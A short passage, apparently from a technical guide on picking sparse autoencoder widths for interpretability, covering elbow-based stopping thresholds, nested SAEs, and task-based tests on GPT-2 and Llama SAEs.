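| Nested SAEs | No | Makes an oversized SAE less harmful | Five widths for about 1.5 times the training time |
| Known concepts or a task | Covers only the listed concepts | The most direct test | Only if the researcher also weighs the cost |

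An elbow is still a reasonable way to limit compute when the aim is good average reconstruction and a somewhat better width would not change the conclusion. It works better as a stated threshold than as a bend judged by eye. For example, a researcher could stop when the next doubling removes less than 10% of the remaining error. For the GPT-2 SAEs of Bussmann and Leask, this rule gives 12,288 latents whether the sweep ends at 24,576 or 98,304, because it compares only neighbouring widths. A researcher with more compute could choose 5% and continue to larger widths.

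It is worth training the next width for longer before stopping, since the elbow at 32k latents on Llama disappeared with ten times the training. Testing a larger width on one task would also show whether the smaller width performs worse in a way that reconstruction error doesn't measure. A flat reconstruction curve is not a good reason to stop if the purpose is to find rare concepts.
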